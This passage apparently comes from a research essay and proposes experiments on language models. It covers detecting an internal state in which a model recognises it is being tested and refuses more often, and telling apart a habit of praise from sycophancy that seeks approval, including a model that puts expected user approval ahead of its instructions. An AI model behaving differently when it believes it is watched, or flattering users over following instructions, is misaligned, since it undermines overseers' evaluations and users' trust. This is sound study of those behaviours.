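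To support the stronger version, researchers would have to find a state that occurs with many different signs of a test. Switching it off should return refusals to their ordinary level without making the model worse at unrelated tasks. The state should also be capable of error, so it should occur when a real customer's message happens to look artificial. It should then stop when the model is given good evidence that the customer is real. If the evidence makes no difference, the state may only indicate that the text looks artificial.

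**Wanting to please.** Researchers can test the weaker version of this claim by asking a model to comment on the same poem, presented at random as the user's work or a stranger's. More praise when the poem is presented as the user's would support the claim. It wouldn't settle whether the extra praise is a fault, because people call a reply sycophantic when it follows the user too closely for the user's own purposes, as Ibrahim and Cheng point out. Someone who wants help putting an opinion into words may need the model to follow them closely.

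If the stronger version is true, the model will stop praising when praise no longer wins approval. Researchers could test this by giving the model a record in which this user rated blunt reviews highest. A model with only a habit of praising would keep praising, while one that aimed at approval would become blunt. But the record might work as a hint about what to write, so researchers should also try a prompt that includes the same record but asks for gentle comments. A model that was still blunt would be putting the user's likely approval ahead of its instructions.
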